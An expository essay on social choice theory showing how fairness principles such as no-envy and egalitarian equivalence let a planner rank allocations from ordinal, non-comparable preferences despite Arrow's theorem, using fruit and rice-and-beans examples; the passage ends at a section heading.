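# Deriving a social ranking from non-comparable preferences by fairness principles

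## The problem and the concepts it requires

A social ranking orders the possible arrangements of a group's affairs from better to worse, based on its members' preferences. Scholars have studied how to construct one since the eighteenth century, at first mainly for elections and later also for taxes, public spending and the division of goods. The main obstacle is that people's preferences have no common unit. Each person can rank her own situations, but her ranking does not show whether she is more satisfied than her neighbour or would gain more from an extra dollar. One line of work, which joins the economics of fair division to the philosophy of equality, still builds a complete ranking by using principles of fairness about the goods people hold, whereas other approaches compare people's satisfaction.

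Ann and Bob must share 14 apples and 14 oranges. Ann finds one apple as good as two oranges, and Bob finds one apple as good as one orange. A planner has to rank the possible divisions. One option is to give each person seven apples and seven oranges. Both would prefer a division in which Ann gets 12 apples and Bob gets the other 2 apples and all 14 oranges, so that division should presumably rank higher. But Ann would also like the last two apples, and Bob would like to keep them. The planner must decide whether it is better for Bob to keep them or for Ann to have them, without knowing who is happier or who would miss the apples more.

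### Goods, preferences and rankings

*A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2011) sets out a standard model for problems of this kind. A bundle is what one person receives of each good, such as 12 apples and no oranges. An allocation lists everyone's bundles. The endowment, written Ω, is the total stock to be shared, and an allocation is feasible if its bundles add up to no more than Ω. Each person ranks all possible bundles and cares only about her own. She prefers more of everything to less, and she likes any mixture of two bundles at least as much as the less favoured of the two.

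An indifference curve contains all the bundles a person finds exactly as good as a given one. Ann's curve through 8 apples and 8 oranges also passes through 10 apples with 4 oranges and 12 apples with no oranges. Most people's curves would bend, but Ann's are straight lines because she always values one apple as much as two oranges.

Preferences of this kind are ordinal, meaning that they rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. An analyst may score Ann's options at two points per apple and one per orange, but squaring each option's total would give the same ranking. Preferences are non-comparable if they give no basis for saying that one person is more satisfied, or gains more, than another. Fleurbaey and Maniquet turn these two ideas into a formal condition. If someone rescales each person's numbers by any increasing function, which may differ from person to person,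 the social ranking must not change.

The least controversial way to get from individual rankings to a social one is the Pareto principle. In its weak form, the principle ranks one allocation above another if everyone prefers the first. A companion condition, Pareto indifference, ranks two allocations equally if everyone is indifferent between them. An allocation is efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto principle places the division with 12 apples for Ann above the equal split. It does not determine who should have the last two apples, because Ann and Bob disagree, and most public policies produce the same kind of disagreement.

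In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the principle without comparing people's satisfaction. Kaldor counted a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers afterwards. Hicks counted it as one if the losers could not have compensated the winners for forgoing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2004), these tests have two basic flaws: the same test can rank one situation both above and below another, and if nobody actually pays the compensation, the losers are still worse off. The tests also tend to favour the rich, who can offer more for what they want.

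A planner who could say who is worst off could use rules such as leximin. Leximin first compares the worst-off people in two situations. If they are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. For example, suppose some measure of advantage could be distributed among three people in three ways: (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). A rule that compares only the minimum ranks all three equally. Leximin ranks (1, 2, 5) lowest because its second-lowest figure is smaller than in the other two, and it ranks (1, 3, 6) above (1, 3, 5) because its highest figure is larger. But to use leximin, the planner needs figures that she can compare across people, and ordinal preferences alone do not provide them.

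### Arrow's theorem and its usual reading

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the problem its general form in 1951. He looked for a procedure that would take everybody's rankings of some set of alternatives and return a single social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on such a procedure:

- Unrestricted domain. The procedure must return a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, because its designer does not know in advance what people will prefer.
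- Social ordering. The result must be a complete ranking without cycles. Majority voting on pairs fails this condition. If one voter ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and another C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.
- Weak Pareto. If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, it must rank higher.
- Non-dictatorship. There must be no person whose strict preferences the social ranking follows in every case, whatever the others prefer.
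- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. Of all the preferences people have, only those between A and B may affect the social ranking of A and B. If people change their minds about C and about nothing else, A and B must keep their order.

Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives no procedure meets all five.

The demand for an unrestricted domain seems unnecessary in the fruit example, where nobody will ever prefer less fruit to more. Arrow conceded that where people value social states only for their own consumption, the procedure need handle only preferences of that type. Some restricted domains avoid his impossibility result. If the alternatives lie along a single line, as with the temperature of a shared room, and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite point, majority voting among an odd number of people yields a proper ranking. Divisions of several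 goods do not lie along a single line, and economists have applied Arrow's theorem to various economic settings.

Arrow admitted only ordinal information because he thought nothing else would be meaningful. He wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Many readers took his theorem to show that ordinal preferences contain too little information for social decisions. The most prominent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, was the economist Amartya Sen. In 1970 Sen rebuilt Arrow's framework with numerical utilities in place of rankings, so that he could vary what the numbers meant. He found that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not remove the impossibility unless the measurements are also comparable between people. Once they are, many procedures become available, including the utilitarian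 sum and rules that favour the worst-off.

The intuition behind this reading is that preferences alone cannot distinguish a transfer from rich to poor from a transfer from poor to rich. Suppose that Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and that the planner considers taking money from Peter to give to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favour the same transfer and Peter would still oppose it. Distinguishing the two cases requires other information, and a comparison of how well off the two men are is the natural candidate.

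A planner can compare Peter and Paul by what they own rather than by their satisfaction, and can observe what they own without access to their feelings. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Social Choice and Just Institutions*, rejected the accepted view along these lines. He argued that Arrow reached an impossibility only by making unreasonable demands, and that more reasonable ones allow a social ranking to rest on non-comparable preferences. He singled out Arrow's demand for independence. To know whether Bob would rather have Ann's fruit than his own, the planner must know how Bob ranks another allocation, in which the two have swapped bundles. Arrow's condition excludes this information, while weaker forms of independence allow some of it and still exclude data on satisfaction.

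The idea is older than Arrow's theorem. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who developed the notion of a social welfare function in the 1930s and 1940s, maintained that one could build it from ordinal, non-comparable preferences using fairness principles. Most economists judged that they had lost the argument that followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on economic justice defends their construction as logically possible, but criticizes them for never specifying which fairness principles they had in mind.

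### Equality of resources

The philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin both held that justice concerns the distribution of resources, not the satisfaction people draw from them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls judged people's positions by their shares of primary goods, which are things useful for almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Economists who took up his principle of priority for the worst-off at first applied it to utilities, and only later noticed that he had meant it for primary goods.

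This choice of currency rests on a view about responsibility. If society tried to make everyone equally satisfied, people with modest aims would have to give up goods to people with expensive ones, because the second group is harder to please. Rawls thought that citizens can adjust their aims to the share they may fairly expect, and that expensive aims therefore give nobody a claim to more. According to *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), Dworkin argued in a two-part article of 1981 that a distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". (By "endowment" Dworkin meant a person's own talents and handicaps, not the stock Ω.) On this view, inequalities are acceptable if they arise because some people invest rather than consume, or choose more profitable work, but not if they arise from differences in ability.

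This view is open to dispute, because people acquire many of their tastes without choosing them. Someone who thinks justice should correct for all bad luck will want to correct for unlucky tastes too. Dworkin instead distinguished a person's ambitions, which she regards as her own, from the circumstances in which she pursues them. Non-comparable preferences are much less of a problem for someone who accepts this distinction, because the planner needs to know what an equal share is, not who is happier. People's preferences help determine an equal share only as their own judgement of what different goods are worth.

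The answer is easy when there is only one good. In *On Environmental Justice, Part II*, Adam and Ben have 200 units of a perfectly divisible good to divide, and supporters of equal division agree that each should get 100. They disagree about the right standard when there are several goods and people value them differently. If Ann and Bob each get seven apples and seven oranges, the division is equal in an obvious sense, but it is wasteful if both would gain from a swap.

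Dworkin's answer was an imagined auction among people who land on a desert island and want to divide everything on it equally. Each person receives the same amount of a token currency, an auctioneer puts every item up for sale, and prices adjust until everything sells. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, the auction is meant to make each person's share reflect its opportunity cost, meaning what other people lose by going without it. Whoever wants something that many others also want has to pay more for it and has less left to spend. The shares are equal because everyone had the same purchasing power, even though their contents may be very different.

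In the fruit example, suppose Ann and Bob have 14 tokens each and every fruit costs one token. Ann spends all her tokens on apples. Bob does not mind which fruit he buys, so he takes the oranges, and everything sells. If apples cost more than oranges, Bob would want only oranges and could afford more than exist, while some apples would go unsold. Economists call the equal-price outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal division. They had studied it well before 1981, and Varian (1985) remarked in *Dworkin on Equality of Resources* that they had already examined many of Dworkin's ideas, in work that seldom reached philosophers. Dworkin added a hypothetical insurance scheme to deal with unequal talents and handicaps, which the auction of external goods does not address.

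### Tests of a fair division

An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to her own. Dworkin called this the envy test and held that an equal division of resources must satisfy it. As the Pomona College lecture notes explain, "envy" here means only that someone would trade bundles, not that she feels the emotion. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm gave the idea its first extensive analysis in 1972. The test requires only ordinal preferences, because each person compares bundles by her own ranking and no one has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

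The auction always produces an envy-free allocation, because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it. More generally, an allocation is envy-free exactly when each person would be willing to choose her own bundle from the same menu. This makes no-envy a plausible reading of equality when there are many goods and tastes differ.

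An allocation can pass the no-envy test without being an auction outcome. Identical bundles pass trivially. The division in which Ann has 12 apples and Bob has 2 apples and 14 oranges also passes, and it is efficient. Varian showed in 1976 that when tastes in a population are varied enough, in the limit forming a continuum, the equal-budget market allocation is the only one that is both efficient and free of envy. In small groups, many other efficient allocations can also be free of envy.

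A weaker test requires that nobody be worse off, by her own preferences, than she would be with an equal share of every good. The auction's outcome just meets this test for Bob, because his 14 oranges are exactly as good to him as seven of each fruit. The whole gain from specialisation therefore goes to Ann.

In 1978, Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed another standard, egalitarian equivalence. An allocation meets it if there is some reference bundle that every person finds exactly as good as her own. To construct such an allocation, they start with the equal split, which gives Ann and Bob seven of each fruit. They then increase this common bundle step by step for as long as the planner can make both people as well off as they would be with it. Giving each person eight apples and eight oranges would take 16 of each fruit, and only 14 exist. But the planner can make both exactly that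 well off by giving Ann 12 apples and Bob everything else. This allocation is efficient, so the planner cannot go beyond eight of each.

| Division | Ann receives | Bob receives | As good to Ann as | As good to Bob as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 7 apples, 7 oranges | 7 apples, 7 oranges | 7 of each | 7 of each |
| Auction with equal budgets | 14 apples | 14 oranges | 9⅓ of each | 7 of each |
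| Egalitarian-equivalent | 12 apples | 2 apples, 14 oranges | 8 of each | 8 of each |

The last two columns contain figures that a planner can compare across people, derived from ordinal preferences alone. Each figure is a quantity of goods, not a level of satisfaction, and each person's own preferences determine the exchange rate. This differs from two common ways of measuring well-being in economics. One uses outward facts such as wealth or life expectancy, which ignore how people themselves weigh the parts of their lives, and the other uses subjective states such as happiness. Ann's 9⅓ and Bob's 7 mean that her bundle is worth a larger equal-parts basket to her than his is to him, but they do not imply that she is happier than Bob.

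The auction and egalitarian equivalence are rival interpretations of equality of resources, and they lead to different conclusions about the two apples. Rules that satisfy no-envy conflict with principles of solidarity, under which everyone should gain when, for example, technology improves. These principles support egalitarian equivalence. However, an egalitarian-equivalent allocation may leave some people envying others, and in some economies with three or more people no efficient allocation is both envy-free and egalitarian-equivalent.

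### Choosing the best and ranking the rest

Most work on fair division looks for an allocation rule, which takes people's preferences and the endowment and selects the best feasible allocations. The auction and the efficient version of egalitarian equivalence are both allocation rules. A social ordering function turns the same preferences, and possibly the endowment, into a complete ranking of all allocations, including the mediocre and bad ones.

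The difference matters when planners cannot have their first choice. Suppose a merchant has already packed the fruit, will not open the boxes, and offers only two packings. One favours Ann, giving her 12 apples and 6 oranges and Bob 2 apples and 8 oranges. The other favours Bob, giving Ann 8 apples and 2 oranges and him 6 apples and 12 oranges. Each packing is inefficient, leaves one person envious, and makes someone worse off than an equal split would. An allocation rule rejects both and gives the planner no reason to choose either. The Pareto principle does not help, because Ann and Bob disagree about which packing is better.

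The planner can still rank the two packings. In the table's last two columns, the packing that favours Ann is worth 10 of each fruit to her and 5 of each to Bob, while the packing that favours Bob is worth 6 to Ann and 9 to him. Leximin ranks the packing that favours Bob higher, because its worse-off person has 6 rather than 5. Adding the figures instead would give a tie at 15. The planner's ranking therefore depends on both the index and the priority she gives to the worst-off, and she has to defend both choices.

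Real planners can usually choose only from a limited set of allocations, for several reasons that Fleurbaey and Maniquet list. A government does not know people's preferences or skills and must give people an incentive to reveal them. It may have only crude instruments, such as a flat-rate tax. It may start from a status quo that it can change only a little. In each case, the feasible options may include none of the allocations that a rule would select. Under mild technical conditions, a complete ranking still yields a best available option, whatever the constraints are.

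A planner might not need a full ranking, because an allocation rule could cover constrained problems as well. Fleurbaey and Maniquet accept this but reply that it makes little difference, because a rule that chooses consistently over a rich enough variety of problems is equivalent to a ranking. An ordinary allocation rule already ranks allocations very coarsely, with the selected ones in one class and all the others tied in another. That ranking violates weak Pareto, since it treats two rejected allocations as equal even when everyone prefers one of them. Koichi Tadenuma, William Thomson and others had earlier used fairness tests to produce finer rankings, but those also fail the Pareto conditions on which Fleurbaey and Maniquet insist.

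## Choosing what the ranking may know about people's preferences

Anyone who builds a complete ranking must first decide which facts about people's preferences may affect it. Arrow's independence condition is very strict. Under it, the ranking of two allocations may depend only on how each person ranks those two. In the case of the merchant's packings, the planner may therefore use only the facts that Ann prefers the packing that favours her and Bob prefers the one that favours him.

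The leximin ranking of the packings depended on more than this. It compared the worse-off person in each packing, whose share was worth 6 of each fruit to them in the packing that favours Bob and 5 in the other. Suppose Bob came to find one orange as good as three apples. He would still prefer the packing that favours him, but the other would now be worth 6½ of each fruit to him instead of 5, and the social ranking would reverse. Arrow's condition rules out this reversal because Ann and Bob each still rank the two packings as before. A planner who wants to use this kind of index must therefore relax the condition, and needs to know by how much.

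### How much of an indifference curve is enough

Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002), in *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, answered this question for the division of goods. They kept preferences ordinal and non-comparable, and looked for rankings that satisfy weak Pareto and anonymity. Anonymity requires that the ranking stay the same when people swap both their preferences and their bundles. This is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, because a rule can favour one person heavily without letting her decide everything.

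Fleurbaey and his co-authors then weakened Arrow's condition step by step. Each variant requires the social ranking of two allocations to stay the same when preferences change only if some further information, such as part of each person's indifference curves, also stays the same. As they added more information, the condition became weaker and more rankings satisfied it.

| Information allowed, besides how each person ranks the two allocations | Can a ranking that satisfies weak Pareto avoid a dictator? | Can it be anonymous? |
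|---|---|---|
| None (Arrow's condition) | No | No |
| Rates of exchange at the bundles | No | No |
| Curves within the feasible region | No | No |
| Curves within a fixed distance of the bundles | Yes | No |
| Points where the curves cross a fixed ray | Yes | Yes |
| Whole curves | Yes | Yes |

In 1989, Bordes and Le Breton proved the result in the top row. In this result, a dictator's preferences have to prevail only when nobody's bundle is empty.

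A person's marginal rate of substitution is the rate at which she would just be willing to trade a little of one good for a little of another, given what she has. Economists would naturally try this information first. If an allocation is efficient, everyone has some of every good, and indifference curves are smooth, then everyone has the same rates. The planner could use these rates like prices to value each bundle and see who has the larger share. But letting the ranking depend on them still leaves a dictator. The proof uses sets of three allocations that people could rank in any order even when their rates at all three are given. Arrow's argument then yields a dictator for each such set. The longest part of the proof shows that the dictator is always the same person, and that her preferences prevail whatever people's rates are.

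**Curves within the feasible region.** For any two allocations, there is a smallest stock of goods that would make both possible. For the two packings it is 14 apples and 14 oranges. The planner may now look at the parts of people's curves that lie within this stock, the feasible region, since it seems reasonable to ignore preferences about bundles that nobody could receive. A dictator is still unavoidable, even if the planner may enlarge the region by any fixed factor, because the region depends on the allocations. If both allocations contain only apples, so does the region, and each curve meets it at a single point, which leaves the planner with only Arrow's information. The proof extends people's curves outside the region until they reach bundles of apples alone, and uses weak Pareto to extend the dictatorship from these allocations to all the others.

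This result matters less to a planner who only ranks divisions of one given endowment Ω and wastes nothing. Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002) pointed out in *The Informational Basis of the Theory of Fair Allocation* that an egalitarian-equivalent ranking then needs no information about preferences outside the feasible region. Nobody holds more than Ω, so everyone's indifference curve crosses the ray through Ω inside that region.

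**Curves near the bundles.** Suppose instead that the planner may follow each curve for a fixed distance from the bundle, say one apple and one orange in either direction. A dictator is then avoidable, however short the distance, but the example that proves this is unattractive. Ann's preferences settle every comparison unless she is so poor in both allocations that her curve through each bundle never exceeds one apple or one orange, in which case Bob's preferences settle it. The planner can tell when this happens because the fixed distance covers the whole curve of someone that poor. Anonymity remains impossible however long the distance is, and adding the enlarged feasible region does not help.

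### Why partial information fails

The companion paper gives a short proof that neither rates of exchange nor curves within the feasible region allow an anonymous ranking. It can be explained using two new people, Carla and Dan, and four bundles: 12 apples, 8 apples, 12 oranges and 8 oranges, each with half a fruit of the other kind. From best to worst, Carla ranks them 12 apples, 12 oranges, 8 oranges, 8 apples. Dan ranks them 12 oranges, 12 apples, 8 apples, 8 oranges.

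There are two ways to divide the apple bundles and two ways to divide the orange bundles:

| Division | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Apples, Carla ahead | 12 apples | 8 apples |
| Apples, Dan ahead | 8 apples | 12 apples |
| Oranges, Carla ahead | 12 oranges | 8 oranges |
| Oranges, Dan ahead | 8 oranges | 12 oranges |

When the planner compares the two divisions of apples, the feasible region contains up to 20 apples but only one orange. For the two divisions of oranges, it contains up to 20 oranges but only one apple. On the diagram, these regions are thin strips along the axes. Fleurbaey and colleagues construct Carla's and Dan's preferences so that their indifference curves are identical inside both strips. Outside the strips, the curves connect differently, so Carla and Dan disagree about whether 12 apples are better than 12 oranges.

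If Dan had the same preferences as Carla, the two divisions of apples would differ only in who gets which bundle, so anonymity would require the planner to rank them equally. The same would hold for the two divisions of oranges. The planner cannot distinguish this case from the real one, because Carla's and Dan's curves are the same wherever she is allowed to look. She must therefore rank each pair equally in the real case too.

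Weak Pareto now produces a contradiction. Both people prefer "apples, Carla ahead" to "oranges, Carla ahead", since Carla prefers 12 apples to 12 oranges and Dan prefers 8 apples to 8 oranges. Both also prefer "oranges, Dan ahead" to "apples, Dan ahead". Since the two divisions of each fruit rank equally, the apple divisions must rank both above and below the orange divisions. If the planner may see further along the curves, the same argument works with bundles large enough that the parts the planner sees again exclude the place where the two people differ.

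### What is enough

The contradiction disappears if the planner can see where people's curves cross a fixed ray, such as the line of bundles with equal numbers of apples and oranges. Carla and Dan rank the four bundles differently, so their curves cannot cross the ray at the same points for all four. The planner therefore has no reason to treat both swaps as neutral.

Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that this information is sufficient with an example that follows Pazner and Schmeidler. Let ω₀ be a reference bundle containing some of every good. A person's index is the smallest number α for which she finds the bundle αω₀ at least as good as her own. The rule ranks allocations by the lowest index in each. It satisfies weak Pareto because if everyone prefers one allocation to another, every index is higher there, so the lowest is too. It is anonymous because the lowest index does not depend on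 who has which index. If the planner uses leximin instead of the minimum, an allocation also ranks higher whenever one person gains and nobody loses.

This takes only one number per person for each allocation. Knowing one point on a curve, even one far from the bundle, is more useful than knowing every detail of the curve near the bundle, provided that the point lies on a line common to everyone. The theorem does not determine which line to use. The paper suggests that ω₀ might be the total stock of resources or express some notion of equity.

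Contour independence, the weakest condition in the table, lets the planner use the whole of each person's indifference curves through her two bundles. Any ranking that needs only a fixed ray satisfies it, and so do many others, which leaves the planner room to impose further principles of fairness. The ranking of the two allocations must still stay the same if Ann changes her mind only about bundles that lie on neither of her two curves. Facts about anyone's satisfaction are always irrelevant.

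Contour independence is older than these theorems. Bengt Hansson studied it in 1973 for abstract alternatives and showed that the Borda count satisfies it. Under the Borda count, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate she ranks below him. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two voters move C to the bottom, A beats B by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's condition. It still satisfies contour independence, because a candidate's score depends only on which candidates each voter places above him, level with him and below him. In a division of goods, an indifference curve gives the same information by separating better bundles from worse ones. Pazner proposed the condition for economic problems in 1979.

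### Selecting an allocation takes less information

Economists had long obtained positive results about fair division, while social choice theory seemed to produce only impossibilities. The usual explanation was that selecting good allocations is less demanding than ranking them all. Kolm asked in 1996 why anyone would want to know the 193rd best alternative. Fleurbaey and colleagues found this explanation incomplete because an allocation rule is also a ranking, though a coarse one, so Arrow's condition applies to it too.

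Arrow's condition is even more damaging for allocation rules, because a rule that satisfies it must select the same allocations whatever people's preferences are. If Ann gets the entire endowment, everyone's preference between this allocation and any other is known in advance, because people always want more. Arrow's condition therefore fixes whether the rule selects one of the two and rejects the other, and so fixes the whole selection. A rule that is also efficient and anonymous must select exactly the allocations in which one person gets everything.

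The familiar rules of fair division avoid this outcome by using more information. To check whether an allocation could result from an equal-budget auction, a planner needs only people's rates of exchange at their bundles. For the efficient egalitarian-equivalent rule, she needs the parts of their indifference curves that lie within the feasible region. The usual explanation is still partly right, because a full ranking has to respect weak Pareto even between two rejected allocations, which requires information from further along the curves.

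### The alternative of comparable utilities

Fleurbaey (2006) points out in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* that Arrow's condition contains two separate restrictions. Suppose each person has a utility function that assigns a number to every bundle. The first restriction lets the planner use only the numbers people reach in the two allocations she is comparing. The second lets her use those numbers only to learn how each person ranks the bundles. The fairness approach drops only the first restriction, so the planner can also consider other bundles, while Sen's programme drops only the second, so she can use utility levels.

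What she can do with the utilities depends on how they compare between people. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, summarises the main results:

- If only levels are comparable, the planner knows who is better off but not by how much. Any increasing function applied to everyone's numbers must then leave the ranking unchanged. Adding utilities fails this test. The sum ranks (1, 6) above (3, 3), but after taking square roots of all the numbers it ranks (3, 3) slightly higher. The lowest number is larger in (3, 3) both times. With some further axioms, work by Sen, Peter Hammond, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in the 1970s left leximin as the only acceptable rule.
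- If only gains and losses are comparable, the planner can add them up without knowing who is better off, and the utilitarian sum becomes available. If ratios are comparable, she can use other formulas, such as the product of utilities.
- If both levels and gains are comparable, more rules are possible. Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that four axioms narrow the choice to leximin and rules that follow the utilitarian sum whenever the sums differ. One of the four, separability, lets the planner ignore people whom the choice does not affect. Sakamoto weakens it and obtains a wider class, including sums that give greater weight to people who are worse off.

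These results specify precisely how to combine utilities, but they assume the comparisons between people have already been made. Someone still has to supply the numbers and defend the claim that a 6 for Ann means the same as a 6 for Bob. The fairness approach avoids that task but requires more information about people's preferences, including preferences about bundles that are not on offer.

Sakamoto does not accept that this second approach works, writing that weakening Arrow's conditions makes no significant difference as long as utilities are ordinal and non-comparable. This is plausible for some of the conditions. In 1984, for instance, John Weymark dropped the requirement that the ranking be complete and obtained rule by an oligarchy. But the claim seems too strong for independence, at least in the division of goods, where the ranking based on a fixed ray satisfies weak Pareto and treats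 everyone alike.

### Whether the approach compares people after all

Using a fixed ray still involves interpersonal comparisons. A planner who concludes from the figures of 9⅓ and 7 that the auction leaves Bob worse off than Ann has compared two people. *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* acknowledges that its rankings compare people, but they compare people's bundles of resources or, more exactly, their indifference curves, not their utilities.

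Critics of Rawls had already questioned whether there is room for such a position. Arrow wrote in 1973 that weighing different primary goods against each other was "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability". In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson posed the difficulty as a dilemma. If an index of primary goods gives each good the same weight for everybody, it imposes one view of the good life on people who do not share it, which philosophers call perfectionism. If the weights follow each person's own preferences, the index seems to measure welfare rather than resources.

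Fleurbaey examined Arneson's dilemma by studying the index separately from the social ranking. He considered three conditions on the index. It should treat two bundles as equal for a person who is indifferent between them, use only her utility at the bundle she has, and depend only on her ordinal preferences. An index that meets all three has to rate everyone with a non-empty bundle as equally well off, which makes it useless. Giving up respect for people's indifference leads to fixed weights and perfectionism, while giving up the restriction to ordinal preferences allows comparisons of welfare. The dilemma covers only these two cases, but an index can also use people's preferences about other bundles, as the fixed ray does.

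Fleurbaey also gives a reason to find these preferences relevant. Suppose everyone has a claim to an equal share of the endowment. If one person prefers an equal share to his bundle and another prefers her bundle to an equal share, he has arguably been treated less well. In the packing that favours Ann, Bob would rather have an equal share, seven of each fruit, than his 2 apples and 8 oranges, while Ann prefers her bundle. The judgement is not about how happy either of them is, but it does require knowing how they rank a bundle that neither has.

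Measuring resources is therefore different from measuring satisfaction. If Ann became twice as happy with every bundle but still ranked the bundles in the same order, her index would stay the same, while a measure of welfare would have to change.

However, the reply does not make the comparison neutral. In the egalitarian-equivalent division, Ann and Bob tie at 8 only because the planner measures their shares in baskets with equal numbers of apples and oranges. Bob comes out ahead if the baskets have three apples to each orange, and Ann does if they have three oranges to each apple. Their preferences are the same in all three cases, so the planner needs a fairness reason to choose one basket over another.

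The index measures each person's bundle by what it is worth to that person, not by the amounts of goods in it. If Ann has 1 apple and 10 oranges and Bob has 9 oranges and no apples, her bundle is worth 4 of each fruit to her and his is worth 4½ of each to him. She counts as worse off, although she has more of both fruits, because most of what she has is the fruit she values less.

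## Turning equality of resources into a condition on the ranking

Ann can count as worse off even when she has more of both fruits. This is awkward for anyone who wants equality of resources, because a person with more of everything seems to have the larger share. Before choosing an index, the planner needs to know what equality of resources requires of a ranking. Economists usually start with a principle about transfers.

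Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, transferring a single good such as money from a richer person to a poorer one does not make a distribution worse, provided the poorer person gains exactly what the richer one loses and does not end up the richer of the two.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, distinguish two ways to extend this principle to several goods. One applies it to each good separately. In the division where Ann has 12 apples and Bob has 2 apples and all 14 oranges, moving apples from Ann to Bob would be acceptable, even though Bob already has more fruit. This approach might suit health care, housing or education if, as specific egalitarianism holds, access to them should not depend on income. It seems too strong for ordinary goods.

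The other version, the transfer principle, applies to whole bundles. Suppose person i has more of every good than person j, and gives j a bundle δ containing some of every good. If i's new bundle, yᵢ − δ, still has more of every good than j's new bundle, yⱼ + δ, and nobody else's bundle changes, then the new allocation is at least as good as the old one.

This principle seems very weak. It does not apply when each person has more of something than the other, as when one has more apples and the other has more oranges. It also allows the planner to rank the allocations before and after a transfer equally. If everyone has the same preferences, it is compatible with the Pareto principle. For example, suppose everyone values a bundle by adding the square roots of the quantities in it. A planner who ranks allocations by the sum of these values across people will approve every transfer the principle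 covers and every change that everyone prefers.

### Two transfers that leave both people worse off

The compatibility ends when preferences differ. Ana and Ben live on rice and beans. Ana values a bundle at three points per kilo of rice and one per kilo of beans, and Ben does the reverse. The points describe only how each of them ranks bundles, so Ana's points are not comparable with Ben's.

| Step | Ana's rice and beans | Ben's rice and beans | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
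|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 and 15 | 0 and 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Ana gives 1 rice, 0.1 beans | 2 and 14.9 | 1 and 8.1 | 20.9 | 25.3 |
| Both get new bundles they find equally good | 6.9 and 0.2 | 17.8 and 2.5 | 20.9 | 25.3 |
| Ben gives 0.1 rice, 1 beans | 7 and 1.2 | 17.7 and 1.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

At the start Ana has more of both foods than Ben, and she still does after her gift, so by the transfer principle the second row is at least as good as the first. Pareto indifference ranks the third row equal to the second. In the third row Ben has more of both foods than Ana, and he still does after his gift, so the last row is at least as good as the third. Together, these rankings imply that the last row is at least as good as the first. But both people prefer the first row to the last, so weak Pareto ranks the first higher.

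Both lose because each gives away mostly the food they value more and the other values less. Each gift takes 3.1 points from the giver and adds only 1.3 to the recipient. The contradiction also arises without Pareto indifference. If Ana gets 7 kilos of rice in the third row instead of 6.9, and Ben gets 2.6 kilos of beans instead of 2.5, both strictly prefer the third row to the second. After Ben's gift each has 22.5 points, still below 24.

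Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that the conflict arises in any population where at least two people have different preferences. A planner cannot avoid it by leaving some pairs of allocations unranked. Judging only small reforms does not help either, because the contradiction can arise among very similar allocations. Tadenuma had explored, using the no-envy test, giving one principle priority and applying the other only where the first does not decide. With the transfer principle, this approach fails whichever principle comes first, because the resulting rankings contain cycles. The planner also cannot avoid the conflict by approving a transfer whenever the recipient envies the giver and the giver does not envy the recipient, because that condition is even more demanding.

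The example changes the stock of food, from 3 kilos of rice and 23 of beans to 24.7 and 2.7. With two people and a fixed stock, the two principles are compatible. If Ana has more of everything than Ben, she has more than half of everything. Ben could have more of everything only if Ana fell below half, which she would never prefer. Changes that both people like therefore cannot reverse their roles, so every transfer goes to Ben. Since he gains at each step, he cannot end up worse off than he began.

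With three or more people, the conflict returns even if the stock is fixed. Suppose there are 100 kilos of each food and Cleo holds whatever Ana and Ben do not. She starts with 97 kilos of rice and 77 of beans, and has 75.3 of rice and 97.3 of beans once Ana and Ben get their new bundles. If Cleo finds these two bundles equally good, all the steps in the table are still possible. Cleo, who has far more of both foods than Ana, then gives Ana 0.1 kilos of each. All three are now worse off than at the start.

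### Having more without being better off

At the start, Ana finds her bundle as good as 7.5 kilos of rice and 1.5 of beans, and Ben finds his as good as 18 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. If they received these bundles instead, neither would be better or worse off, but Ben would now be the one with more of both foods. Who has more of everything can therefore depend on which of several equally good bundles each person holds, so a planner who respects their preferences cannot treat having more of everything as proof of being better off.

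Fleurbaey attributes this to the mix of goods. Someone with a large bundle may be further from the mix she would like than someone with a smaller bundle is from his. Ana would accept 8 kilos of rice for her whole bundle, but Ben would find 8 kilos of rice much worse than his 8 kilos of beans. *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* accepts, as a consequence, that the better-off person must sometimes be the one who has less of everything.

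The same difficulty arises when a planner compares bundles with an average. In *Two Criteria for Social Decisions*, Fleurbaey (2004) considers the condition that an allocation is at least as good as another if every bundle in it contains more of each good than the other's average bundle. Suppose Ana has 8 kilos of rice and Ben has 8 kilos of beans, so the average bundle is 4 kilos of each. Under this condition, giving both people 5 kilos of each would be at least as good, but it would reduce both from 24 to 20.

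### The indexing dilemma

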